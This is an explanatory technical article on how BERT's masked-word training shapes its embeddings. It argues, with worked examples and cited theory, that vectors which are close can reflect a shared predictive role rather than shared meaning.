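# How masked-word prediction shapes embeddings, and why similar vectors need not have similar meanings

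## Embeddings, distance and learning by filling in hidden words

A masked language model is a neural network that learns from text by filling in hidden words. For each hidden word, the network builds a vector, a long list of numbers, and uses it to guess the word. Researchers and engineers also use such vectors, called embeddings, to measure how similar words or texts are, and they commonly take a small distance between two embeddings as a sign of similar meaning.

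Vectors that work well for predicting a hidden word can be poor guides to meaning. The sentences "___ was convicted of fraud" and "___ won the medicine prize" say very different things about the person in the gap, yet almost every name that fits the first also fits the second, as do "she" and "he". Training the network to guess the missing word therefore does little to make its vectors for the two gaps differ. If the vectors are close, the shared candidates explain why, and the closeness isn't evidence that the sentences mean the same thing. The candidates differ when the gap is moved. "Jury" or "court" fits "The ___ convicted her of fraud", while "committee" or "academy" fits "The ___ awarded her the medicine prize", so the network now needs vectors that distinguish the trial from the prize to guess well.

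### Tokens, vectors and cosine

Language models read and predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google introduced the best-known masked language model in *BERT* (2018). The model, also called BERT, has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens. Common words are single tokens, and rarer ones are split into several. In the smaller version of BERT, every vector has 768 numbers, so one can think of it as an arrow in 768-dimensional space.

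The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{|u|\,|v|}$$

The numerator, the dot product, multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the arrows' lengths. The value is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The textbook chapter *Embeddings* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives an example with vectors of three numbers, which count how often "pie", "data" and "computer" occur near a word in Wikipedia. "Information" has the counts (5, 3982, 3325), "digital" (5, 1683, 1670) and "cherry" (442, 8, 2). The cosine of "information" with "digital" is 0.996, and with "cherry" 0.018. Because each number in this example is a count, anyone can see why two vectors are close, but the 768 numbers inside BERT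 have no such labels.

Raw cosines from models like BERT can also mislead. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) point out in *Masked Language Models* that even two randomly chosen words can have a cosine close to 1 in the final layer, because all the vectors lean in a common direction and a few dimensions with very large values dominate the result. A cosine of 0.9 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the typical cosine of unrelated pairs in the same layer. A common remedy is to subtract the average vector and divide each dimension by its standard deviation before computing the cosine.

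### How BERT learns

In each training text, BERT's training procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random for the model to predict. It replaces 80% of these with a mask token and 10% with a random token, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. Devlin and colleagues illustrate this with "my dog is hairy". If the procedure picks "hairy", the model usually sees "my dog is" followed by a mask, sometimes "my dog is apple", and sometimes the original sentence. In all three cases it has to predict "hairy".

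The odd-looking mixture answers a practical worry. The mask token never appears in the ordinary text that people later feed to the model, and Devlin and colleagues wanted the model to keep a useful vector at every position, masked or not. The mixture turned out to be dispensable: Wettig (2023) reports that using the mask token alone worked best on most tasks. (BERT had a second training task as well, judging whether one passage really followed another. RoBERTa, a later model of the same design, dropped it.)

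GPT-type models instead learn by predicting the next token at each position from only the tokens before it. BERT uses the tokens on both sides of the one it predicts, so its training has to hide that token.

BERT's encoder, the part that reads the text, starts with one vector per position. This is the sum of a vector for the token, a vector for its place in the sequence and a vector marking which of two passages it belongs to. Twelve layers then revise these vectors (24 in the larger version). In each layer, an operation called attention mixes into every position a weighted sum of information from all the positions, and a small network then transforms the result. The starting vector at a masked position contains nothing about the sentence, because it is the same mask vector everywhere apart from the place in the sequence. Meng, Krishnan and colleagues (2023) note in *Representation Deficiency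 in Masked Language Modeling* that everything that helps predict the hidden word therefore has to come from the other positions as the vectors pass through the layers.

Between the last layer and the guess sits the prediction head. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, set out its steps for BERT. Write $h$ for the encoder's last vector at the masked position. The head multiplies $h$ by a matrix, adds a constant vector, applies a smooth nonlinear function (GELU) and normalises the outcome, which gives a final state $z$. It then scores every token $w$ in the vocabulary by taking the dot product of $z$ with a fixed vector $e_w$ for that token and adding a constant $b_w$. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

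$$p(w)=\frac{\exp(e_w\cdot z+b_w)}{\sum_{w'}\exp(e_{w'}\cdot z+b_{w'})}$$

Suppose the vocabulary held only "Emily", "Michael" and "Tuesday", and the model gave them scores of 2, 2 and 0 for the blank before "was convicted of fraud". Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of about 47% for each name and 6% for "Tuesday".

The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token actually in the text, here 0.76 if that token was "Emily" and 2.76 if it was "Tuesday". Training adjusts all the numbers in the model to lower the average loss over the chosen positions. Only one answer is correct in any single text, but similar gaps recur with different names, and over many texts the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token fills such a gap. These true probabilities are the gap's target distribution. Under certain conditions,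 equal target distributions force equal final states. The loss has no separate term for what the sentence says, so fraud and prizes affect it only by changing which tokens are likely, at this gap or another.

Textbook formulas, including those of Jurafsky and Martin and of Meng and colleagues, usually skip the first steps of the head and multiply $h$ directly by the token vectors. This shortcut is harmless for most purposes, but it hides the difference between $h$, the vector people extract from BERT and compare, and $z$, the vector that BERT uses to make the prediction. The head also makes its own contribution to the prediction. When Kobayashi and colleagues removed one constant vector from the head's normalisation step in the smaller BERT, the divergence between the model's average predictions and the word frequencies of its training corpus rose from 0.20 to 0.39. Part of BERT's general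 preference for common words therefore comes from the head, regardless of the sentence.

### Three vectors called "the embedding"

People speak of "the embedding of Emily" and may mean any of three vectors.

The first is the input vector, which the model looks up in a table whenever the token "Emily" appears. It is the same in every text. The second is the context state, the vector that the encoder holds at one position of one text, at a given layer. If "Emily" occurs in a thousand sentences, the smaller BERT produces a thousand context states for it at each of twelve layers. A masked position also has context states, although no name is visible there, and the fraud and prize sentences concern these states. The third is the output vector, $e_w$ in the formula above, which the head uses to score "Emily" as a candidate for a gap. Each token has one output vector, just as it has one input vector.

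Inconsistent labels in the literature add to the confusion. Jurafsky and Martin call the vectors that leave the encoder "output embeddings". *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (2016) instead applies the term to the table of vectors used to score the candidates. The claim that "similar words have similar embeddings" may hold for one of the three vectors but not another.

BERT uses a single table for input and output vectors, so two of the three are the same. Chung, Févry and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Rethinking embedding coupling in pre-trained language models* that all the pre-trained models they knew of did this. Sharing the table saves space, since it takes up 21% of the smaller BERT's parameters, but the same vector must then both give the encoder useful information about a visible word and help distinguish likely from unlikely words for a gap.

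Prediction seems to shape a shared table more than lookup does. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, compared two training runs of OLMo-1B, an open next-token model, one with a shared table and one with separate tables. After fitting a linear map between the tables, they found that the shared vectors had an average cosine of 0.72 with the separate output vectors and only 0.53 with the separate input vectors. They attribute this to early training, when the corrections from the output side are much larger, and boosting the corrections from the input side reduced the bias. These numbers can't be assumed to hold for BERT, which has a different objective, though the two sets of corrections compete there too. If the output side also dominates in BERT, even the vector it looks up for a visible "Emily" largely reflects which gaps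 "Emily" fills. Many large models, including Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, now keep two tables.

### Meaning and predictive role

"Meaning" has many senses, but three are enough here: what a text says, and hence what would make it true; what a word applies to; and whom or what a name refers to. Jurafsky and Martin give a test that fits these senses. Two words are synonyms if one can replace the other in any sentence without changing the conditions under which the sentence is true. "Car" and "automobile" pass, or nearly pass, this test. "Emily" and "Michael" fail it because "Emily won the medicine prize" may be true while "Michael won the medicine prize" is false.

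The predictive role of a context is the set of tokens it leads one to expect, with their probabilities, and the predictive role of a token is the range of contexts it fits. The substitution test for predictive role, unlike the one for meaning, checks only whether the new sentence is about as likely to appear in text as the old one. "Emily" and "Michael" are close to interchangeable by this test. Masked training rewards a model for capturing predictive roles, so it rewards capturing meaning to the extent that meaning affects those roles.

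It often does show, and the distributional hypothesis is the standard reason for expecting the two to go together. The linguist Zellig Harris observed in 1954 that words such as "oculist" and "eye-doctor" turn up in the same surroundings, with the difference in meaning between two words "corresponding roughly to the amount of difference in their environments". The British linguist J.R. Firth supplied the slogan, "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". Jurafsky and Martin show the idea at work on "ongchoi", a word few English readers know. Someone who reads that it is delicious sautéed with garlic and superb over rice, and that its leaves come with salty sauces, and who has seen spinach, chard and collard greens described in much the same words, will conclude that it is a leafy green, and will be right. (Firth and Harris make an uneasy pair of founders: Brunila and LaViolette, in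 *What company do words keep?*, find two divergent theories of meaning in their work, one of them confined to the internal workings of linguistic form.)

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Distributional Semantics* states the distributional hypothesis as the claim that similar meaning results in similar distribution. Jurafsky and Martin state the converse, that words in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Inferring meaning from an embedding requires the second version, which does not follow from the first because words can share contexts for reasons other than shared meaning. Harris himself claimed less. As Sahlgren (2008) reads him, he held that members of the same basic linguistic class behave alike in their distribution, and "Emily" and "Michael" clearly belong to one class. Sahlgren also doubts that it is clear "in what sense it is meaning that is conveyed by distributional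 patterns", a remark quoted in *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues, 2024).

### Why generic names make a good test

A generic name gives little information about its bearer and could be swapped for many others. Emily and Michael are generic, and so is a variable name like a1 in a computer program. Renaming a1 to b7 throughout the program doesn't change what it does. But if b7 already stands for something else, replacing a1 with b7 in a single line may change what the program does, because that line now refers to something different.

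The vectors for "cat" and "dog" may be close because the words share many contexts or because the animals are alike (both are furry, four-legged pets), and for most pairs of words it is similarly hard to tell which explanation is right. Generic names share nearly all their contexts but refer to different people or things, so if their vectors are close, shared reference cannot be the reason. Jurafsky and Martin report an older example from word2vec, a method that learns one fixed vector per word from its neighbours. With only two words of context on either side, the nearest words to "Hogwarts" were the names of other fictional schools, such as Sunnydale and Evernight. The vectors reflected the kind of thing the name stands for much more than which school it was.

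The qualification "nearly all" matters. "Emily" makes "she" more likely later in the sentence, and first names also hint at a language and a generation, so telling them apart can help a model predict words. The same name can also refer to different things. In Jurafsky and Martin's examples, "Washington" refers to a man born into slavery, a sports team, a city and a government. All four share one input vector and one output vector, so only a context state could distinguish them.

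Outside any text, the names "Emily" and "Michael" have hardly any meaning to differ in, so it is fair to say that their close vectors are no mistake. But swapping the names in a sentence can change what it means. A clerk who swaps them in a verdict records the conviction of the wrong person.

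## Why equal predictions force equal vectors

When the same tokens fit two masked positions in the same proportions, the training loss is lowest if the model's final vector is the same at both. The proof takes a few lines of algebra on the softmax formula and doesn't depend on how the encoder works, but it requires conditions that real models only partly meet. It is much harder to show that positions with similar predictions have similar vectors.

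### From probabilities to a vector

In the softmax formula, the sum over the vocabulary cancels when one divides the probability of token $a$ by that of token $b$. With $z$ for the final state at the gap, $e_a$ and $e_b$ for the output vectors and $b_a$ and $b_b$ for the constants, taking logarithms gives

$$(e_a-e_b)\cdot z=\log\frac{p(a)}{p(b)}-(b_a-b_b)$$

The logarithm on the right is the log-odds of the two tokens. If the model's predictions match the target distribution exactly, the equation holds with the target probabilities on the right for every pair of tokens. The output vectors and constants are the same at every gap, so only the log-odds can differ from one gap to another.

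Each pair of tokens fixes how far $z$ extends in one direction, that of $e_a-e_b$. In the smaller BERT, $z$ has 768 numbers, so 768 pairs whose differences point in independent directions determine it completely. The differences are then said to span the space. Now suppose that two gaps have the same target distribution, and call their final states $z$ and $z'$. Subtracting the equations for one gap from those for the other leaves

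$$(e_a-e_b)\cdot(z-z')=0\quad\text{for every pair } a,b$$

Only the zero vector is at right angles to a set of directions that spans the space, so $z=z'$.

Spanning takes at least 769 tokens, and BERT has about 30,000. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) call this requirement, together with a matching one on the states, the "diversity condition". They consider it easy to satisfy for GPT-2, whose vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens far exceeds the number of dimensions in its vectors. They also include BERT in the family of models they study, which is correct if we take $z$, rather than the encoder's last vector $h$, as the model's representation of the context.

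An exact match is a strong assumption, because 768 numbers can't reproduce every possible distribution over 30,000 tokens. The states still come out equal without it. For fixed output vectors, the loss at one gap is a convex function of $z$, shaped like a bowl. If the differences span the space and every token has at least a tiny probability, the bowl has a single lowest point, where the model's probabilities $\hat p$ satisfy

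$$\sum_v \hat p(v)\,e_v=\sum_v p(v)\,e_v$$

At the best state, the average output vector is the same under the model's probabilities as under the true ones. Two gaps with the same target distribution have the same loss function and therefore the same best state. Gaps with different target distributions can also share a best state, because those distributions can have the same average output vector. So a shortage of dimensions can make more states coincide, but it can't separate the states of gaps with equal target distributions.

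This argument assumes that the encoder can place any vector at any gap. A real encoder computes all its vectors with one set of weights, so it may fail to give the gaps in two very different-looking sentences the same vector, even where that would lower the loss.

### Four gaps worked through

The effect appears even in a model with four tokens and a state of two numbers. Let the output vectors be (1, 1) for "Emily", (1, −1) for "Michael", and (−1, 0) for both "river" and "canal", and let all the constants be zero. The first coordinate separates names from waterways, and the second separates the two names.

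| Gap | Emily | Michael | river | canal | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ___ was convicted of fraud | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.02 | (1.589, 0) |
| B: ___ won the medicine prize | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.02 | (1.589, 0) |
| C: Emily rowed down the ___ | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.48 | (−1.589, 0) |
| D: ___ rowed down the river | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.02 | (1.589, 0) |

The output vectors for the two names differ by (0, 2) and their log-odds are zero, so the second coordinate of the state for A is 0. The output vectors for "Emily" and "river" differ by (2, 1), and their log-odds are log(0.48/0.02), or 3.178. Because the second coordinate is 0, the first is half of 3.178, or 1.589.

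A and B have identical states, with a cosine of 1, although one sentence reports a crime and the other an honour. This is false semantic similarity, because the states are close due to a shared predictive role, not a shared meaning. C and D are the same sentence, "Emily rowed down the river", with a different word hidden in each. Their states point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1. This is false dissimilarity, because the texts mean the same but have different targets. The rowing sentence with its first word hidden also has a cosine of 1 with the fraud sentence, although their meanings are unrelated.

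The vectors for A and B stay close even without the exact ties in the table. Suppose "Emily" is more likely to be the prizewinner, so that the targets for B become 0.60, 0.36, 0.02 and 0.02. The state for B moves to (1.573, 0.255), and its cosine with A is still 0.987. Odds of five to three between the names turn the vector by only about nine degrees, because a name is still much more likely than a waterway in both sentences.

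With too few dimensions, different true probabilities can also lead to the same best state, as the example shows. If the rowing sentence mentioned Venice, the true probabilities for C might be 0.70 for "canal" and 0.26 for "river". The average output vector would be the same as before, so the best state would still be (−1.589, 0), and the model would still predict 0.48 for each word. It could do better only if training moved the output vectors of "river" and "canal" apart.

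### The same argument for tokens

The equation treats states and output vectors symmetrically, so the argument also works in reverse. If the ratio $p(a)/p(b)$ is the same at every gap, then $e_a-e_b$ has the same dot product with every state, so it is at right angles to every difference between two states. If those differences span the space, $e_a=e_b$. The two tokens needn't be equally common. If "Michael" were twice as likely as "Emily" at every gap, a constant $b_v$ that was 0.69 higher for "Michael" could account for the difference.

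In the original table, "Emily" and "Michael" are equally likely at all four gaps, so using (1, 0) for both would fit just as well. In a real model, the two vectors differ because a minority of contexts, such as those with "she", favour one name.

No two real names occur in exactly the same contexts, and Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, proves a version of the result for tokens whose contexts are merely similar. A context there can be the preceding tokens or the visible tokens around a mask, so the theorem covers BERT's kind of training too. Write $p(c\mid a)$ for the probability that the context is $c$ when the target is token $a$. The Hellinger distance $H$ compares two tokens by the overlap of these distributions:

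$$H^2(a,b)=1-\sum_c\sqrt{p(c\mid a)\,p(c\mid b)}$$

It is 0 if the two tokens have the same distribution over contexts and 1 if they share no context at all. With $D$ for the distance between the two output vectors, the theorem gives

$$\sqrt{1-e^{-\beta^2D^2/8}}-r\;\le\;H(a,b)\;\le\;\sqrt{1-e^{-B^2D^2/8}}+r,\qquad r=\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{\min(p(a),p(b))}}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the model's average prediction error, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the extra loss from using the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. If $\varepsilon$ is tiny, two tokens must have nearby vectors when their contexts are similar and distant vectors when their contexts are different.

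The proof starts by using Bayes' rule to convert the probability of a token given its context into the probability of a context given the token. A model that estimates the first accurately also estimates the second accurately, at least for tokens common enough to noticeably affect the average loss. Only the output vector varies from token to token in the model's estimate of the second distribution, so the distance between two tokens' output vectors controls how much their context distributions overlap.

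The constants $\beta$ and $B$ bound how much the states vary along the directions in which output vectors differ. The condition that is hardest to satisfy is $\beta > 0$, which plays the same role as the spanning condition. Wang's main theorem also uses a softmax without the constants $b_v$, so tokens with equal output vectors must have equal probabilities. If two tokens have identical contexts but different frequencies, the model then can't fit the data perfectly while giving them equal vectors. BERT's softmax includes these constants, which allow tokens with equal vectors to have different probabilities, and Wang discusses such constants as an extension.

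The most restrictive term is $r$, the frequency of the rarer token. Since $H$ never exceeds 1, the inequality constrains it only if $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $r$. For a first name that makes up one token in 100,000, the average error would have to be below 0.00001. Practical language models are unlikely to be that accurate, so for most names the theorem describes a tendency but doesn't guarantee it.

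Wang's simulation suggests that the tendency holds well beyond the cases the theorem covers. It used 48 tokens in 16 groups of three, where tokens in the same group had identical context distributions but different frequencies. A small transformer learned to predict the next token from the previous three, using 500,000 examples and no information about the groups. Over the 120 pairs of groups, the distance between the groups' vectors had a Spearman correlation (a correlation of ranks) of 0.79 with the difference in their contexts. The prediction errors were between 0.074 and 0.144, depending on the architecture, while the average token frequency was about 0.02. The theorem therefore guaranteed nothing for a typical pair even here, but the pattern still appeared. Because the model was trained to predict the next token, the simulation doesn't directly test masked models.

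Wang describes tokens from the same group as synonymous and the recovered distances as semantic geometry. The theorem is only about contexts, and the link to meaning relies on the distributional hypothesis. By the simulation's standard, two names generic enough to appear in exactly the same contexts would be synonyms.

### Same predictions, different angles

The loss doesn't fix the vectors completely. As Wang points out, multiplying every state by an invertible matrix $M$ and every output vector by the inverse of $M$'s transpose leaves every dot product unchanged. The predictions and the loss therefore stay the same too.

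In the four-token example, we can multiply the second coordinate of every state by ten and divide that of every output vector by ten without changing any token's probability at any gap. But this changes which vectors are close. The output vectors for "Emily" and "Michael", originally at right angles, become (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), with a cosine of 0.98. The cosine between the states for the fraud gap and the modified prize gap falls from 0.987 to 0.52.

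The predictions also stay the same if we add (10, 0) to every state, lower the constants of the two names by 10 and raise those of the two waterways by 10. The states for C and D then become (8.411, 0) and (11.589, 0), and their cosine changes from −1 to 1. This is another reason to subtract the average vector before computing cosines.

These changes are invertible, so they keep equal vectors equal and different vectors different. They can't separate the states for A and B in the original table or merge those for C and D. Equal targets therefore give equal states in every version of the model. When two targets differ slightly, how small the cosine between their states is depends on the version.

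Apart from shifts that the constants allow, the two models' vectors can differ only by a linear transformation. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) proves that if two models assign the same probabilities in every context, and the diversity condition holds, then a linear transformation turns one model's states into the other's. The result is exact only with unlimited data and complete convergence. In experiments ranging from small simulations to GPT-2, separately trained models became more linearly similar as the amount of data and the models' capacity increased. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) reports very good linear alignment between GPT-type models trained independently on the same data. *All or None* (2024) extends the theory to models that violate the diversity condition or have vectors of different lengths, for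 which the correspondence is looser.

A and B therefore coincide in every model of this family that meets the condition and fits the same target distributions exactly.

### Contexts that allow the same words

The loss does not determine the angles between vectors, so something else in training must. In *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024) analyse one possibility, a small penalty on vector size. Their unconstrained-feature model replaces the whole network with two tables of freely adjustable vectors, one for each distinct context in the training text and one for each token. Both tables are chosen to minimise the loss plus the penalty. The penalty prevents arbitrary stretching, because shrinking one set of vectors means enlarging the other to keep the same scores. Once the scores are fixed, the tables can differ only by a rotation, which leaves cosines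 unchanged. Zhao and colleagues then let the penalty shrink towards zero, as a stand-in for very long training.

A token that never follows a context in the training text has a target probability of zero, so its log-odds against any token that does follow are infinite. The vectors therefore grow without end as the fit improves. Zhao and colleagues prove that the growing part of the scores depends only on the set of tokens that follow each context, while the frequencies of those tokens affect a part that stays finite. In this limit, the vectors of two contexts followed by the same set of tokens therefore point in the same direction, even if the frequencies differ. They call this subspace collapse.

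The four-token example shows how the model can still predict the frequencies correctly. If the odds between "Emily" and "Michael" at the prize gap stay at five to three, but the probabilities of "river" and "canal" each fall from 0.02 to one in a million, the state becomes (6.545, 0.255) with the output vectors held fixed. The second coordinate is unchanged and still produces the right odds between the names. The first has grown so much that the second barely affects the angle, and the cosine with the fraud gap rises from 0.987 to 0.9992.

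This claim is stronger than saying that equal targets produce equal states, because a name would not need to be equally frequent in fraud reports and prize announcements. If each name occurred at least once in both kinds of sentence, the cosine would approach 1.

Zhao and colleagues tested the prediction on a four-layer transformer trained on text from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They limited the data to a vocabulary of 104 tokens and about 400 distinct contexts of five words, and used vectors of 128 numbers. They trained the transformer until the loss was within about 0.0001 of its lowest possible value. The cosines among its states then closely resembled those from the two-table model and those calculated from the data alone. The contexts "boy named Timmy. Timmy" and "kid called Lilly. She" ended up close together because similar words follow both. Word vectors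 tended to group by part of speech, with verbs such as "go", "eat" and "sing" near one another.

Even when two contexts share only some of their possible next tokens, their states should be closer the more tokens they share. Zhao and colleagues derive this relationship exactly for a fully symmetric case and support it as an approximation elsewhere with experiments. A 12-layer transformer trained on 100 of the stories also fitted the pattern, with close alignment between contexts that had identical sets of next tokens and low similarity between those that had none in common.

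The same mechanism can produce vectors that do reflect meaning. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, trained a model on sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". They broke the table of which subjects go with which attributes into its main components. The strongest component separated plants from animals, and the second mostly separated mammals from other animals. They also argue, using a simpler loss, that stronger components are learned earlier. In these sentences, the attribute's meaning affects which subjects are possible. For example, an apple can't complete a sentence about an organism that hunts in groups. Changing "fraud" to "the medicine prize" hardly changes the list of possible names, so this mechanism does little to separate their vectors.

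The assumptions behind subspace collapse are far from ordinary practice. The proof requires vectors with at least as many numbers as the vocabulary has tokens, but the smaller BERT's vectors have 768 numbers for a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. The proof also requires the loss to be at its lowest possible value. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that current large models don't reach this minimum, and they treat the shrinking penalty only as a heuristic proxy for what gradient descent does. The algebra is the same whether the context lies before the missing token or on both sides of it, so the two-table argument should carry over to masked prediction, but their experiments used only next-token models.

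### When predictions are only nearly equal

In real text, the fraud and prize gaps don't have identical target distributions. For example, "Curie" is more likely in the prize sentence. Suppose its probability is one in 10,000 there and one in a million in the fraud sentence. Its log-odds against "Emily" then differ by 4.6 between the two gaps, which is nine times the change when the odds between "Emily" and "Michael" went from 1:1 to 5:3. To fit the targets exactly, the two states must reproduce this difference, and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens contains many other improbable words with differences of their own. A perfectly trained model could therefore give the two sentences clearly different states because of words that almost never fill either gap.

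Training does little to correct errors on rare names. If the model missed the difference for "Curie" and predicted one in a million at the prize gap, its average loss there would rise by about 0.0004. Missing the change in the odds of "Emily" and "Michael" would raise the loss by about 0.03, over 80 times as much. An imperfectly trained model will probably learn the common names first and may never learn much from the rare ones.

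Nielsen and colleagues prove that when some probabilities are near zero, two models can make almost the same predictions with very different vectors. Their theorem compares two models on the same inputs, not two contexts in one model. They construct pairs of models that favour the same answer for every input but arrange the answers differently in space, and then lengthen the output vectors. As the vectors get longer, both models become more confident and their predictions get closer. When the length goes from 3 to 18, the KL divergence between the models falls from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation between their representations, which is 1 if the two are linearly related, stays at or below 0.001. A tiny difference in predictions therefore doesn't guarantee that two models have similar representations, even allowing for a change of coordinates.

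That pair of models is artificial, but Nielsen and colleagues also trained image classifiers with two-dimensional representations. In one training run the cluster of trucks lay between cars and ships, and in another it lay between cars and horses. The two runs had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, and the mean canonical correlation between their representations was 0.55. But their predictions were not close, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. The experiment shows that equally good models can have different representations, but not how often this happens when models make nearly equal predictions. In a separate experiment on synthetic data, wider networks had more similar representations.

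The difficulty lies partly in how one measures closeness. KL divergence weights each log-ratio by its probability, so it nearly ignores rare tokens, whereas the equation for $z$ weights every log-ratio equally. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, therefore compare logits, the scores that go into the softmax. They prove that if two models' logits are close enough on average, their representations are close to linearly related. A small KL divergence guarantees this only if no token's probability ever falls below some floor, and even then the bound is weak. With 30,000 tokens, the floor can be at most 1/30,000, and the bound on the squared logit distance is then more than 12 million times the KL divergence.

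The choice of measure also affected training. Nielsen and colleagues trained "student" models to imitate a "teacher" that classified pictures of birds and whose vectors also encoded attributes such as crest colour. Students trained to match the teacher's probabilities by KL divergence classified the birds well, but a linear classifier could predict the attributes from their vectors barely better than chance. Students trained on a version of the logit distance kept much of this information. The experiments used images and synthetic data, so the size of the effect in language models is unknown.

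Exactly equal targets give equal best states, but nearly equal targets don't by themselves guarantee nearly equal states. For sentences such as A and B, one therefore has to measure whether the fraud and prize gaps end up with close states in a trained BERT.

### Structure that appears before the collapse

The argument so far assumes that each context recurs with many different fillers, but long passages seldom recur word for word. If "Emily was convicted of fraud in Leeds last Tuesday" occurs once in the training data, the only filler for that exact context is "Emily". If a model had a separate, freely adjustable vector for every context, the vectors for all the "Emily" contexts would point in one direction and those for all the "Michael" contexts in another. The vectors for a fraud sentence and a prize sentence would then coincide only if both sentences involved the same name.

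Theorists call this arrangement neural collapse. States with the same label merge, and if the labels are equally common, the resulting groups are equally far apart. Language models clearly learn more about a context than its label. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied how models could do so when each context has only one recorded answer.

The researchers trained small transformers on three artificial languages. In the simplest, each input has an arbitrary ID number, a shade and a variety of shape, such as "768 dark-red small-circle", and the correct answer is "red-circle". There are 800 inputs and eight answers. Under the loss, "red-circle" is no more similar to "red-square" than to "blue-star". Yet after 30 passes through the data, the similarity of two states closely followed the number of attributes (colour and shape) their inputs shared.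 After 10,000 passes this pattern had weakened, and the states were approaching an arrangement that depended only on the answer. Larger models showed both stages more clearly.

The other two languages are somewhat closer to real ones. In one, the classes of the subject and verb together determine the class of the object, much as "the girl ate the ___" and "the cat devoured the ___" take different objects. In the other, the relevant word depends on a nested, tree-like structure. The early grouping appeared in both, but the later collapse was less complete, and in the tree-structured language the narrower models kept more of the early pattern.

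Zhao and colleagues reproduced the early stage without a transformer, using a model that adds up word vectors and scales the sum to a fixed length. They proved that, given suitable starting values, the first step of training pushes the states of inputs with shared attributes together. Without the scaling, the model reached the attribute-based arrangement and stayed there. So inputs with shared attributes start out with similar states because the network processes them with the same weights. Whether that similarity later disappears depends on details such as normalisation and the length of training.

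Real language models mostly see a given text only once or a few times, so they may never reach the final stage. Their states may then reflect similarities between texts that don't appear in the recorded fillers. This also helps to explain how a model can treat fraud sentences as a type with many possible names, even though each sentence came with just one. Zhao and colleagues caution that they haven't tested training on fresh data, and that short contexts, unlike long ones, do recur with different continuations.

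"Semantic" has a narrow sense in this work. The attributes that shaped the early states were the ones that determined the answer. The ID number, which was irrelevant to the answer, had almost no effect on those states in some of the models. When the hidden word is a generic name, the difference between a conviction and a prize might be more like the ID number than the colour, though nobody has tested this.

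### Before the prediction head

The equation at the start of the argument determines $z$, but embeddings usually come from the encoder's last vector $h$ or from an earlier layer. Equal values of $z$ don't imply equal values of $h$, because the steps between them can discard information. For example, the GELU function turns an input of −3 into −0.004 and an input of −5 into about −0.000001, so a difference of 2 between two contexts shrinks to about 0.004. The normalisation step then removes differences in overall scale. The encoder could in principle keep the distinction between fraud and a prize in $h$ without affecting the predicted name.

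Wang points out that the complexity of the head affects how much information the states have to carry. If the head only takes dot products, the encoder has to do the rest of the computation, so its states must match the predictions closely. A more elaborate head, like BERT's, can do part of that computation, so the states need not match the predictions as closely. Nielsen and colleagues describe the corresponding theory for layers before the last as an open problem. In the artificial languages, Zhao and colleagues found that the answer-only arrangement was generally strongest near the output, while earlier layers could still show the similarities between the inputs.

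## What each layer holds, at hidden and at visible words

The layers below the final state can keep details of the text that the final state drops. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) tracked how the representations of individual words change across the layers of three models, and found that the changes depend on what each model learns to predict.

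### One architecture, three objectives

Voita and colleagues trained three copies of a six-layer transformer encoder, with context states of 512 numbers, on the same 5.8 million English–German sentence pairs. All three started from the same weights. One learned to translate the English sentences into German. The other two used only the English sentences, one learning to predict the next token and the other to fill in hidden tokens by BERT's recipe.

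Differences between the models should therefore come from the objective. As a check, Voita and colleagues retrained the models from different starting weights, which changed the states much less than changing the objective did. The findings also held for English–French data and for training sets of other sizes.

In a language model, each context state has to predict the target at its own position at the top layer, and on the way up it also has to pass information to other positions through attention. For example, when a next-token model processes "Emily was convicted of fraud", the state at "Emily" has to predict "was", but it also has to give later positions the information that the sentence is about Emily. In the translation model, a separate decoder generates the German sentence from all the encoder's top states together, so none of the encoder's states predicts a word.

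### The information bottleneck

Voita and colleagues based their expectations on the information-bottleneck theory developed by Naftali Tishby and colleagues. The theory uses mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a state is equally likely to come from "Emily" or "Michael". If the state always reveals which name it was, it carries one bit of information about the name. If it only shifts the odds to four to one, it carries 0.28 bits, and if the odds stay even, it carries none.

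Write $X$ for the input, $Y$ for the target and $Z$ for the state. The theory looks for the state that minimises

$$I(X;Z)-\beta\,I(Y;Z)$$

The first term penalizes every detail of the input that the state retains. The second rewards information about the target, and $\beta$ sets its weight relative to the penalty. The best state keeps only the details that help to predict the target. At the fraud and prize gaps, an ideal bottleneck would therefore discard almost everything that distinguishes the crime from the honour, just as the best final state does. Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky argued in 2015 that the successive layers below the final state move towards this optimum by discarding irrelevant detail.

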